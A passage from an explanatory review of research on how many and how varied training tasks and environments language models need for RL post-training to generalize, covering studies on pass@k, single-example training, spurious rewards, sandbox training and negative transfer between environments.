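With few tasks, the network behaved as if it had memorised the hidden sets and was checking which of them best fitted the examples. This worked very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With many tasks, it behaved like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the eight numbers from the examples and works for any hidden set. The switch came at around 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) tasks. Further training moved the network towards the memorised solution below that threshold and towards the general one above it.

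Even above the threshold, a network that had perfectly memorised all the hidden sets would make slightly smaller errors on the training tasks than one using the general method. Presumably training doesn't find this solution because the advantage becomes too small and the memorisation too demanding. The threshold of 16,000 applies only to this problem and these networks, and its similarity to some of the CoinRun figures is a coincidence.

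### Instruction tuning

The game agents and these small transformers were all trained from scratch, whereas instruction tuning starts with a pretrained language model. It trains the model to imitate correct answers to written instructions for many tasks. This usually involves no reinforcement learning, but researchers have tested it in much the same way, by measuring how performance on unseen tasks changes with the number of training tasks.

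Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. A task might be to find the longest palindrome in a string or to rewrite a question. Each task has a definition and an average of about 3,100 examples, so it is closer to one of RLVE's problem generators than to a single bug report.

Wang and colleagues reserved 12 whole categories of tasks for testing and removed any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task. This left 757 English tasks for training and 119 for testing. Their 11-billion-parameter model scored 9.9 ROUGE-L points higher on the unseen tasks than OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer.

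Performance on unseen tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, so each doubling added about the same gain. The curve had not levelled off at 757 tasks. Extra examples of the same task helped much less, and performance stopped improving at about 64 examples per task, around 2% of the average number available. CoinRun also showed more benefit from variety than from repetition.

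Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, trained models of up to 540 billion parameters on as many as 1,836 tasks. Performance on held-out benchmarks improved with the number of tasks, but most of the improvement had come by 282 tasks. Chung and colleagues suggest that the later tasks may not have been different enough to teach the model anything new, or that instruction tuning may mostly help a model express knowledge it already has from pretraining, which doesn't require many tasks.

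The two studies disagree less than they seem to. If each doubling of the number of tasks, starting from one, added the same amount, 282 tasks would provide 75% of the gain from 1,836. Even a logarithmic curve that never levels off would therefore look nearly flat by 282 tasks. Chung and colleagues also added tasks by whole collections, and the last 1,554 came from Super-NaturalInstructions, so the kind of task changed along with the number. The flattening may partly reflect what that collection contains.

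Their first explanation fits both the empty-room experiment and He and colleagues' results. The second depends on pretraining, which makes game agents a poor comparison for language models. A CoinRun agent starts with random weights and has to learn from pixels and rewards what an obstacle looks like and how to jump over it. A language model given a bug report has already been trained on a great deal of code, including many fixes for similar bugs. It should therefore need fewer tasks to learn a general method, so the thousands of levels that game agents needed are not an estimate of how many environments it needs.

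The game experiments also tested an easier kind of generalization than most developers want. The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, while a developer who trains a model on copied websites wants it to handle unfamiliar software. Even a perfect score on new CoinRun levels doesn't show exactly what the agent learned, because the coin is always at the right-hand end and an agent can collect it just by heading right past the obstacles.

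## Does RL create capabilities or draw out existing ones, and how little training material is enough?

A language model begins RL post-training with skills from pretraining, so RL could raise its scores by making it use those skills more consistently or by teaching it new ones. The number of tasks a developer needs depends on which of these happens. Suppose a model can fix a certain kind of bug but often stops without running the tests. A few tasks might be enough to train it to run them consistently, which would help in every repository. If the model lacks information about how a company's accounting software handles refunds, some training tasks have to involve refunds in that software or something similar.

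### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL by pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary average score. Pass@k at a large *k* shows which problems a model can solve at all, even if only rarely.

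The experiments compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model with versions that other researchers had trained with RL, using six mathematics benchmarks. The RL-trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Tests on coding and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

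For example, a base model might solve problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it might solve A in 90% of attempts and never solve B.

| Attempts (*k*) | Average pass@*k*, base model | Average pass@*k*, after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 32 | 74% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

RL could cause the loss on B if B needs a different approach from A. Few groups of eight attempts at B contain a success, so most of the training signal comes from A and reinforces the approach that works there. Even if the success rate on B stayed at 2%, pass@1 would rise to 46% while pass@128 remained at 96%.

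In Yue and colleagues' own RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. They also checked whether the base models were guessing the final answers. The base model produced at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 very hard but solvable primary-school problems, and the RL-trained model did so for 23 of its 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

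Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. They base this partly on the probability that the base model assigns to the RL-trained model's answers, but they measured it on only two competition problems. Their pass@k curves are stronger evidence because they cover several model families and kinds of problem. A model trained to imitate the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed above its base model at every *k*, so pass@k can detect new abilities.

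These results still leave RL a lot of room to improve models. With all six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the RL-trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. The base model's ability to produce a correct answer somewhere in 256 attempts doesn't help a user who can't tell which answer is correct. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training, or training with several rounds of interaction with an environment, would let a model solve problems that its base model can't.

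### Longer training and combinations of skills

Researchers at NVIDIA have tried much longer training on more varied tasks, an approach they call ProRL (prolonged RL). In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The 37,000 puzzles came from 96 generators much like those in RLVE. Training stalled or became unstable several times, and the researchers restarted it by resetting the reference copy that the model is penalised for drifting from. RLVE's developers later continued training a ProRL model.

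Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on the puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong tags and lost marks even on simple arithmetic. On several harder kinds of puzzle, including games, the model often made little progress. Liu and colleagues suspect it lacked the necessary skills or background knowledge, and suggest giving it worked examples before RL. They measured average scores rather than pass@k at a large *k*, so their gains are compatible with either side of the dispute.

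Other researchers ask whether RL can combine known skills into something new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a multi-step task is the product of the chances of completing each step. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task 12% of the time and a 100-step task 0.003% of the time. Raising its reliability to 99% per step increases those rates to 82% and 37%. In 128 attempts at the 100-step task, the original model would have about one chance in 300 of succeeding at least once. A pass@128 test would therefore show a new capability after the improvement, even though the model had learned no new kind of step.

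By the same arithmetic, the model would almost never earn a reward on the 100-step task, but it could learn from 20-step tasks and become reliable enough to attempt the longer one. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments on artificial problems. RL improved only the versions of a model that sometimes reached a full solution, and mastering the individual steps wasn't enough. Once the researchers had taught the model to combine steps, so that it occasionally succeeded, RL produced large gains.

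This explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that the base model could already solve some of the time, where RL can only improve the success rate. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which RL appeared to teach models to combine skills from pretraining, but says it remains unclear how far models can learn completely new skills. It also cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, RL can succeed only if the base model already has a reasonable probability of producing good answers.

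*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) claims more direct evidence of new abilities. It reports 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in RL but a clear one by the end, and argues that RL built the corresponding behaviours from scratch. But a behaviour that appears in one answer out of a thousand would also be hard to detect in an average, and pass@k finds such rare behaviours in base models.

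### Training on a single example

If RL mostly draws out existing skills, a model might need very few tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case of a single mathematics problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They filled every training batch with 128 copies of the problem, and the model attempted each copy eight times. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

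| Model | Before RL | One problem | Two problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 41.3 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 19.8 |

One of the problems is to find the wind speed that would produce a certain pressure on a sail. The smaller Qwen model could already do everything except reliably take the cube root of 2,048 at the end. In 58% of attempts it answered 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, but the answer key gives 12.8. Training on this problem nevertheless raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36% to about 74%.

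Wang and colleagues found their main examples by training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training. The ranking wasn't essential, since training on most of the single problems they tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points. Training on one problem doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed, either. The best run on the sail problem used 1,024 attempts per step and about 1.9 million in total. By then the model was writing multilingual gibberish in its answers to that problem, though its answers to other problems were still readable and mostly correct.

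Much of the gain did not depend on learning from correct answers. The training formula includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varying its output. When Wang and colleagues removed everything else, including the reward for a correct answer, the smaller Qwen model's MATH500 score still rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. The complete formula with the sail problem raised it to 74.8%, so the entropy bonus alone achieved roughly 70% of that improvement. Setting the sail problem's answer to 929,725, which the model never produced, gave 64.4%, about the same as the entropy bonus alone. Setting it to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes produced, gave only 57.0%.

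For many of the problems used alone, Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to better formatting. They also attribute a similarly large part of the improvement from the full set to formatting. The original models often failed to present a final answer in the expected format. A model needs to learn that format only once, and it can do so from almost any problem. Some problems, including the one about the sail, produced a clear gain beyond better formatting.

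Adding problems helped more when the model had already learned to reason at length. Wang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Training on one problem raised its score on the 2023 AMC competition from 60.9% to 71.6%, and training on 1,209 raised it to 80.6%. Current developers are closer to this situation, since their models can already format an answer and work through a problem step by step.

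*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the idea with a single problem that combines several subjects. Training on it improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology as well, and worked better than training on larger datasets. But all of these tasks fit in a prompt and have one short answer, so the model doesn't have to learn how an environment responds to its actions.

### Random and wrong rewards

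The grader's accuracy may matter as little as the number of problems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. In the first version of the paper, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 from rewarding the right format.

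Random rewards reinforce mistakes as readily as correct answers. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from training on them to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much an update can change the probability of each word fragment. With a limit of 20%, a fragment with a probability of 90% can rise to certainty, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to write. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing Python code, which it cannot run. With spurious rewards, the share of its answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%. If those answers are correct more often than its others, writing more of them raises the score.

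The same rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, models from other developers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two of the task types tested. That model hardly ever wrote code before or after training, so a preference for code can't explain those two cases.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have located the layers responsible for this recall. But its tests count a question as leaked whenever the model gets it right only after training,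 so they can't distinguish recalled answers from ones the model has learned to work out.

Contamination is probably not the whole explanation either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, covers a third position, that clipping has too little effect to matter and that random rewards can help any sufficiently strong model, including some outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's output less varied, which can also lock in poor solutions. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, and the review describes the cause as unresolved.

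The reported gain from RL also depends on how accurately researchers measured the original model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the pre-RL scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. If a paper underestimates the original model, for example because of a poor prompt, some of the apparent gain could be achieved by improving the prompt, without RL. The training prompts also affect the gain. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math improves with random rewards when it trains on mathematics problems. With random rewards and ordinary chat prompts, it hardly improves on the MATH benchmark and gets worse on AMC problems.

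Qwen2.5-Math does improve on older benchmarks when trained with random rewards, as first reported. But the broader idea that correct rewards hardly matter has not held up, because the effect is unreliable in other models and largely disappears on the 2025 AIME competition, which took place after the model's release.

These findings also weaken the case for training on one example, which rests mostly on the same Qwen models and benchmarks. On AIME 2025, one problem no longer looks almost as good as the full set. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 6.7% to 10.8%, while the full set of 1,209 problems raised it to 14.6%. However, the test has only 30 questions, so these gains amount to about one and two more correct answers, and the difference could be chance.

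### One sandbox for many kinds of question

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, tested limited training material in a setting closer to an agent's work. They gave models a basic computer in a container, with a command line, a file editor and a command for finishing the task. The models trained on questions about documents such as encyclopedia entries, news, fiction and academic tests. These documents were files in the container, often mixed with irrelevant ones, so the model had to find the information it needed. The researchers also used RL to train a second group of models on the same kind of material without the container, answering in text alone.

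The table gives the models' scores when they had access to the sandbox during testing. The small model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the coding model is Qwen3-Coder-30B, which was already good at using tools.

| Test | Small, before | Small, RL without sandbox | Small, RL in sandbox | Coding, before | Coding, RL without sandbox | Coding, RL in sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 33.1 | 53.3 | 41.5 | 40.9 | 42.7 |
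| Physics | 25.6 | 26.0 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 | 50.4 | 63.3 | 54.0 | 57.1 | 56.7 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Long documents | 10.5 | 14.1 | 17.6 | 23.9 | 21.9 | 36.1 |
| Following instructions | 29.0 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 39.3 | 38.0 |
| Software engineering | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 48.0 |

The small model improved on every test, although its training included none of the benchmarks and no tasks aimed at mathematics or coding. It trained for only 150 steps of eight tasks each, so it used at most 1,200 different tasks. The coding model used at most 400.

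Part of the small model's gain came from RL teaching it to use the sandbox sensibly, a skill that helped in many subjects. Before training, it scored 46.0 in mathematics when it answered in text but only 32.5 with the sandbox, where it averaged 24 turns per task and accomplished little. After training, it needed only seven turns and scored 53.3. That is 21 points above its original sandbox score but only 7 above its original text-only score. In chemistry, the gain over the text-only score was also about 7 points.

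The coding model had less room to improve, and its results were mixed. RL in the sandbox raised its score on long documents by 12 points, while RL without the sandbox lowered it by 2. But the same sandbox training lowered its score for following instructions by 2.3 points when it was tested with the sandbox and by 3.0 when tested without it. Its biomedicine score with the sandbox also fell slightly. RL without the sandbox gave slightly better results in physics, chemistry and following instructions. Only the small model improved consistently across subjects, although Cheng and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

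Software engineering is the closest of these tests to long agentic work, and the sandbox made almost no difference there. The small model gained 1.6 points, or eight more of the benchmark's 500 problems, with either kind of RL. When Cheng and colleagues instead trained it in a sandbox on software engineering tasks, it reached 17.4%, solving 23 more problems than after training on documents. That training barely helped it in other subjects and lowered its physics and chemistry scores with the sandbox. General practice with a computer did not replace training on coding tasks, even though both kinds of training used commands and files.

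### How far the results extend to long agentic tasks

Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, repeated the pass@k comparison on tasks that require tools, varying both the number of attempts and the number of interaction rounds. Contrary to Yue and colleagues, they found that the RL-trained model pulled further ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew. Imitation training on matched data reduced the range of tasks the model could solve, so Zhai and Shao attribute the improvement to the model's own exploration.

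*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, is less optimistic and argues that RL has left the limits of base models largely in place. It attributes this to the enormous number of possible actions, the scarcity of rewards, and the fact that the model learns only from its own attempts. Zhai and Shao's comparison is better evidence about tool use because it tests the question directly. But a widening gap doesn't prove that RL taught the model any new individual skill, since making each of the many steps in tool use more reliable could produce the same curves.

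This distinction matters less to developers of agents than it does in the debate about mathematics. A model that completes a 100-step job 37% of the time is useful in a way that one with a 0.003% success rate is not, whether or not it could already do every step before training. Developers need to know which training tasks will produce that improvement.

The results on minimal data probably extend to general habits, such as presenting answers correctly, searching files before answering, and not wasting turns. The sandbox experiment suggests that around a thousand tasks in one environment can teach a small model many of these habits. Models that already have them, like Qwen3-Coder and presumably the leading developers' models, have less to gain.

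There is much less reason to expect one example, or one environment, to be enough for a long task than for mathematics problems. A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, and the Qwen models' pretraining included a great deal of mathematics. An agent in unfamiliar software has to find out what each action does, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

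## What happens when only the number of environments changes?

To measure what extra environments add, researchers can train copies of one model on different numbers of environments and test all the copies on environments held out of training. But they can't keep both the total number of tasks and the number of tasks per environment the same. If every run uses 7,680 tasks, each environment supplies 384 when there are 20 environments but only 48 when there are 160, so a poor result with 160 might just mean that the model had too little practice in each. If every environment supplies 256 tasks instead, the run with 160 environments uses eight times as many tasks as the run with 20, so a good result might come from the longer training.

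At least four recent studies have compared different numbers of environments. In three, the models received only text, and training on more environments mostly helped. In the fourth, the model had to process images, and adding environments beyond a certain point made the model perform worse.

### From one puzzle to 256

The widest comparison comes from Zeng and colleagues, who used their RLVE suite of 400 text-puzzle environments. They set aside 50 randomly chosen environments for testing and built training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments from the rest, each including all the smaller sets. The smallest set contains only multiplication. The second adds division, sorting and Euclid's game, and the third adds tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network.

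They trained four models separately on each set, with the same training settings every time. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The others were 1.5-billion-parameter models that had already learned to reason at length, one by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and two through further RL. Each weight update used 128 tasks with 16 attempts at each, not counting tasks on which every attempt earned the same reward. The test had 50 tasks from each held-out environment, or 2,500 in total, and each model made one attempt at each task.

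All four models did better on the held-out environments with each larger training set. On a test of this size, a one- or two-point difference between two runs could be chance, but the same ordering in all four models probably isn't.

RLVE keeps generating new tasks and makes them harder as the model improves, so the models trained only on multiplication did not run out of material. By step 400, the run with 256 environments had used 51,200 tasks, an average of 200 per environment. A model trained for as long on the smallest set would have trained on 51,200 multiplication tasks. Spreading the same amount of training over more environments worked better, much as it did when Cobbe and colleagues trained game agents on more levels.

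The experiment gives less information about how quickly the benefit of adding environments shrinks. The first two increases are fourfold, or two doublings each, while the last is sixteenfold, or four doublings. The last increase could therefore bring the largest gain even if each doubling helped less than the one before.

The held-out environments also come from the same suite as the training environments, and some closely resemble environments in the largest training set, which has 256. In one test environment, the model must find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The largest training set includes one environment about counting such trees and another about finding them in networks with one-way links. The test also includes a Countdown number puzzle and a Skyscraper puzzle, and the largest training set contains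 a variant of each. None of these similar environments is in the set of 16. Some of the improvement from 16 to 256 may therefore come from practising puzzles that nearly match the test, rather than from better general reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a model on all 400 environments and tested it on six established benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. They started from a later version of NVIDIA's ProRL model, which had stopped improving on its original tasks after more than 20,000 hours of computing on H100 processors. About 1,100 more hours on the 400 environments raised its average benchmark score by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training for 3,600 hours raised it by 0.49 points.

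A model that has stopped improving on one collection can evidently still learn from another. The number of environments may not explain this, because the new tasks were also of different kinds, and their difficulty adapted to the model. ProRL's original collection was already varied. Training on only 40 of the 400 environments and testing on the same benchmarks would have shown whether the other 360 were necessary.

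The same caution applies to a second comparison, which started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitation, without RL. Training on the 400 puzzle environments raised its average score about 2 points more than training for the same number of steps on DeepMath-103K, which contains roughly 103,000 mathematics problems. The model trained on puzzles did better in programming and logic, where training on mathematics problems is at an obvious disadvantage. It also did better on two of the mathematics benchmarks and about equally well on the AIME competitions, although none of the environments targeted those tests.

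DeepMath-103K cost about $138,000 to build and took about 127,000 GPU hours. Zeng and colleagues wrote their environments by hand, after finding that language models had trouble producing unambiguous instructions and reliable graders. They don't report what that labour cost.

### The same number of coding tasks in four environments

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, kept the number of tasks at 20,000 and compared one environment with four. A larger language model wrote the tasks, each based on a short Python function. In the first environment, induction, the model being trained gets a description and example inputs and outputs, and has to write the function. In abduction, it gets the function and an output, and has to find an input that produces that output. In deduction, it has to predict the output for a given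 input. In fuzzing, it gets a function and a test, and has to find an input that makes the test fail.

These are more like what He and colleagues call structural variants than entirely new environments. They all use short Python functions, but they differ in the form of the answer and how the grader checks it.

Sancaktar and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B's base model on 20,000 induction tasks and another on 5,000 tasks from each of four environments. The four-environment model scored higher in mathematics, which neither set of tasks included. In programming, its pass@1 was slightly lower but its pass@10 was higher. The induction-only model also began to overfit to easy programming problems, which hurt its performance on medium ones. The researchers saw no such overfitting in the four-environment model.

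Only induction requires the model to write a program, as the programming benchmark does, so the second copy had a quarter as much directly relevant practice and scored almost as well. Either the model learned little from the last 15,000 induction tasks, or it learned something from the other environments that made up for missing them. The first explanation is plausible because, in the same study, performance levelled off early with both 25,000 and 81,000 real programming-contest problems.

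Task difficulty may also have affected the comparison. The synthetic induction tasks were mostly easy, and in separate runs, models trained only on easy problems did worse on medium and hard problems than models trained on medium ones. Replacing three quarters of the induction tasks could have helped partly by removing easy problems.

The mathematics results are also uncertain because both tests, MATH500 and the 2024 AIME, are older than Qwen3, and earlier Qwen models improved on old mathematics benchmarks even with random rewards. Sancaktar and colleagues found similar improvements with Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to Qwen. However, the Llama experiment compared the four synthetic environments with 25,000 real contest problems, so the source of the tasks changed along with the number of environments.

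### From 50 to 85 sets of tools

In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write and test 85 environments with 842 tools in total. The environments are small imitations of services for purposes such as travel, shopping, finance and office work, and each has its own database and tools. To book a hotel, for example, the model being trained may first have to request a list of hotels, because the booking tool needs an identifier that appears only in that list. Since each environment has its own data, they are more separate from one another than the four coding environments are.

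Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 or all 85 environments. They tested the models on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a model calls the right functions over several exchanges with a user. Every model improved with each increase in environments. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which Xu and colleagues describe as diminishing returns.

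The first step adds 25 environments, though, and the second adds only 10. With all 85 environments, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose 15 points, from 33.5 to 48.5. If every environment had contributed equally to that gain, the first step would have added 4.4 points and the second 1.8. The first gain would therefore be larger even if returns were constant. The gain per environment fell only if the first step added more than 2.5 times as many points as the second.

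If scores instead rose with the logarithm of the number of environments, a common form of diminishing returns, the first gain would be about 3.2 times the second. Three measurements per model are too few to distinguish a ratio of 3.2 from one of 2.5, especially when the second gain may be under 2 points. The curve is good evidence that more environments helped, but we can tell almost nothing from it about whether the benefit was shrinking.

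The result is also only partly about RL. For each number of environments, the models first learned to imitate successful attempts and then trained with RL. With all 85 environments, imitation raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 10.75 points, and RL added another 4.25. The smaller sets of environments presumably also had fewer tasks, since every task belongs to particular environments.

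Xu and colleagues also compared their models with models trained on two larger collections by other researchers, EnvScaler and Agent World Model (AWM). The overall score in the table is the average across BFCL and three other tool-use benchmarks.

| Collection | Environments | Training tasks | BFCL multi-turn, 4B | BFCL multi-turn, 8B | Overall, 4B | Overall, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | – | 33.5 | 41.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
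| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 45.0 | 51.9 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 40.8 | 42.3 | 25.5 | 28.7 |

AWM has the most environments and the lowest scores, but its developers used only RL, while the other two collections also include tasks for imitation. When Xu and colleagues skipped EnvFactory's imitation stage, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.4 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, barely above AWM's 40.8. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.4, compared with AWM's 42.3. Much of EnvFactory's apparent advantage over AWM therefore comes from imitation. Even so, AWM's models did no better with six times as many environments, which suggests that differences in how people build environments and tasks can outweigh a large difference in number.

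EnvScaler also plots performance against the number of environments, but for supervised fine-tuning (training by imitation), so its curve is not evidence about RL.

### When more environments made a model worse

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported a contrary result in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*. They collected 200 environments that show the model images. In one, the model sees a room from a first-person view and has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. Others include Othello, Texas hold 'em, sliding cars out of a traffic jam and reading a circuit diagram. They kept 30 environments for testing and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that accepts images, on increasingly large sets of the others. As in the RLVE experiment, each larger set contained the smaller ones.

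In the first experiment, every run used a total of 7,680 tasks, so adding environments left fewer tasks for each one. Scores rose and fell as the number of environments grew, with no steady improvement. The model might have had too little practice in each environment, so a second experiment used 256 tasks per environment. Success on held-out environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160.

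Zhu and colleagues also tested the models on new tasks from the 20 environments that were in every training set. Success on these tasks peaked at 66.3% with 40 training environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. Both models had trained on 256 tasks from each of the 20 shared environments, so less practice in them can't explain the lower score. Training on 120 more environments seems to have undone some of what the model learned in the shared 20, or kept it from learning as much there. This is negative transfer, a loss of performance in some environments caused by training in others.

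The damage could also come from longer training. The run with 160 environments used 40,960 tasks, four times as many as the run with 40. Long RL runs can become unstable whichever environments they use, as ProRL's did. A run on 40 environments with 1,024 tasks from each would have shown whether longer training alone causes the damage.

Run length can't explain why larger sets sometimes did worse in the first experiment, because all of its runs were equally long. But the larger sets also gave the model less practice in each environment, which could explain the worse results. Negative transfer is the only one of these explanations that could account for the results of both experiments.

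### How training in one environment can undo training in another

The attempts in one environment produce a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change the model's weights to earn more reward there. If *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ are the gradients from two environments, their cosine similarity is

cos(*g*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ) = (*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ) / (|*g*ᵢ| |*g*ⱼ|)

A value of 1 means both environments change the weights in the same direction, 0 means the directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. When the value is negative, a small update that improves the model in one environment makes it worse in the other.

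When a batch mixes environments, the update roughly follows the sum of their gradients, so an environment with a large gradient can make the model worse in another whose gradient conflicts with it. Suppose the gradients from two environments have a cosine of −0.5. If they are equally large, the update still improves the model in both environments, but by less than if there were no conflict. If the second gradient is three times as large as the first, the update makes the model worse in the first environment.

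Zhu and colleagues tested whether the conflicts come from the games or from the images by making text versions of some environments, with the same rules but the picture described in words. The image versions had more strongly negative cosines. They then trained a separate model on each of six environments, and one model on all six. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Environment | Text, untrained | Text, own model | Text, mixed | Images, untrained | Images, own model | Images, mixed |
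|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition table | 16.5 | 37.5 | 36.1 | 7.8 | 27.8 | 26.1 |
| Mini Sudoku | 55.2 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 41.7 | 72.9 | 59.1 |
| Counting rectangles | 11.0 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 6.5 | 56.0 | 51.5 |
| Rotating a matrix | 72.5 | 92.0 | 93.3 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Spiral matrix | 76.2 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 18.8 | 43.5 | 40.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe questions | 47.6 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 32.8 | 45.1 | 39.3 |
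| Average | 46.5 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 22.1 | 48.4 | 43.2 |

With text, the mixed model scored 1.3% lower on average than the separate models, and with images it scored 10.7% lower. Zhu and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign of stronger negative transfer with images. But every run used 7,680 tasks, so the mixed model practised about a sixth as much in each environment as the model that specialised in it. It would probably have scored lower even if the environments didn't conflict. With images, its average was still nearly double the untrained model's.

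A more direct test is to compare the separate models with the untrained model in environments they hadn't trained on. The text and image versions each have 30 pairs of a training environment and a different test environment. Scores fell in six of the text pairs, by up to 5.5 points, and in nine of the image pairs, always by less than 3 points. Many of the gains were much larger. With images, training on matrix rotation raised the score on spiral matrices from 18.8% to 45.8%, slightly above the score of the model trained on spiral matrices.

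Training on these six environments together therefore did more good than harm, even with images. The gradients and the larger gap suggest that images make conflict worse, but a model that has trouble reading images may also need more practice. The fall from 66.3% to 42.1% is much better evidence of harm, and it appeared only with far more than six environments.

### Thirty selected environments against 170

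If some environments conflict and others duplicate each other, a model might learn as much from a well-chosen subset as from the whole pool. To choose a subset, Zhu and colleagues collected 40 attempts in each environment, half from the small Qwen model and half from the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 broke the attempts down into abilities, such as identifying the target's position, and merged equivalent ones, leaving 72 core abilities across the pool.

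The selection starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the environment with the highest value of

new abilities covered − similarity to the closest environment already selected − conflict with the most opposed environment already selected

Conflict is the absolute value of the most negative cosine similarity, or zero if none is negative. The set contained 30 environments by the time it covered every core ability.

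The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on the 30 held-out environments. For the twenty that need a single reply, the score is the percentage of tasks solved. For the other ten, which involve several rounds of interaction, it is a normalised total reward.

| Training environments | Tasks per environment | Single reply | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | About 45 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
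| All 170 | 256 | 20.5 | 9.8 |
| 30 chosen at random | 256 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 selected | 256 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

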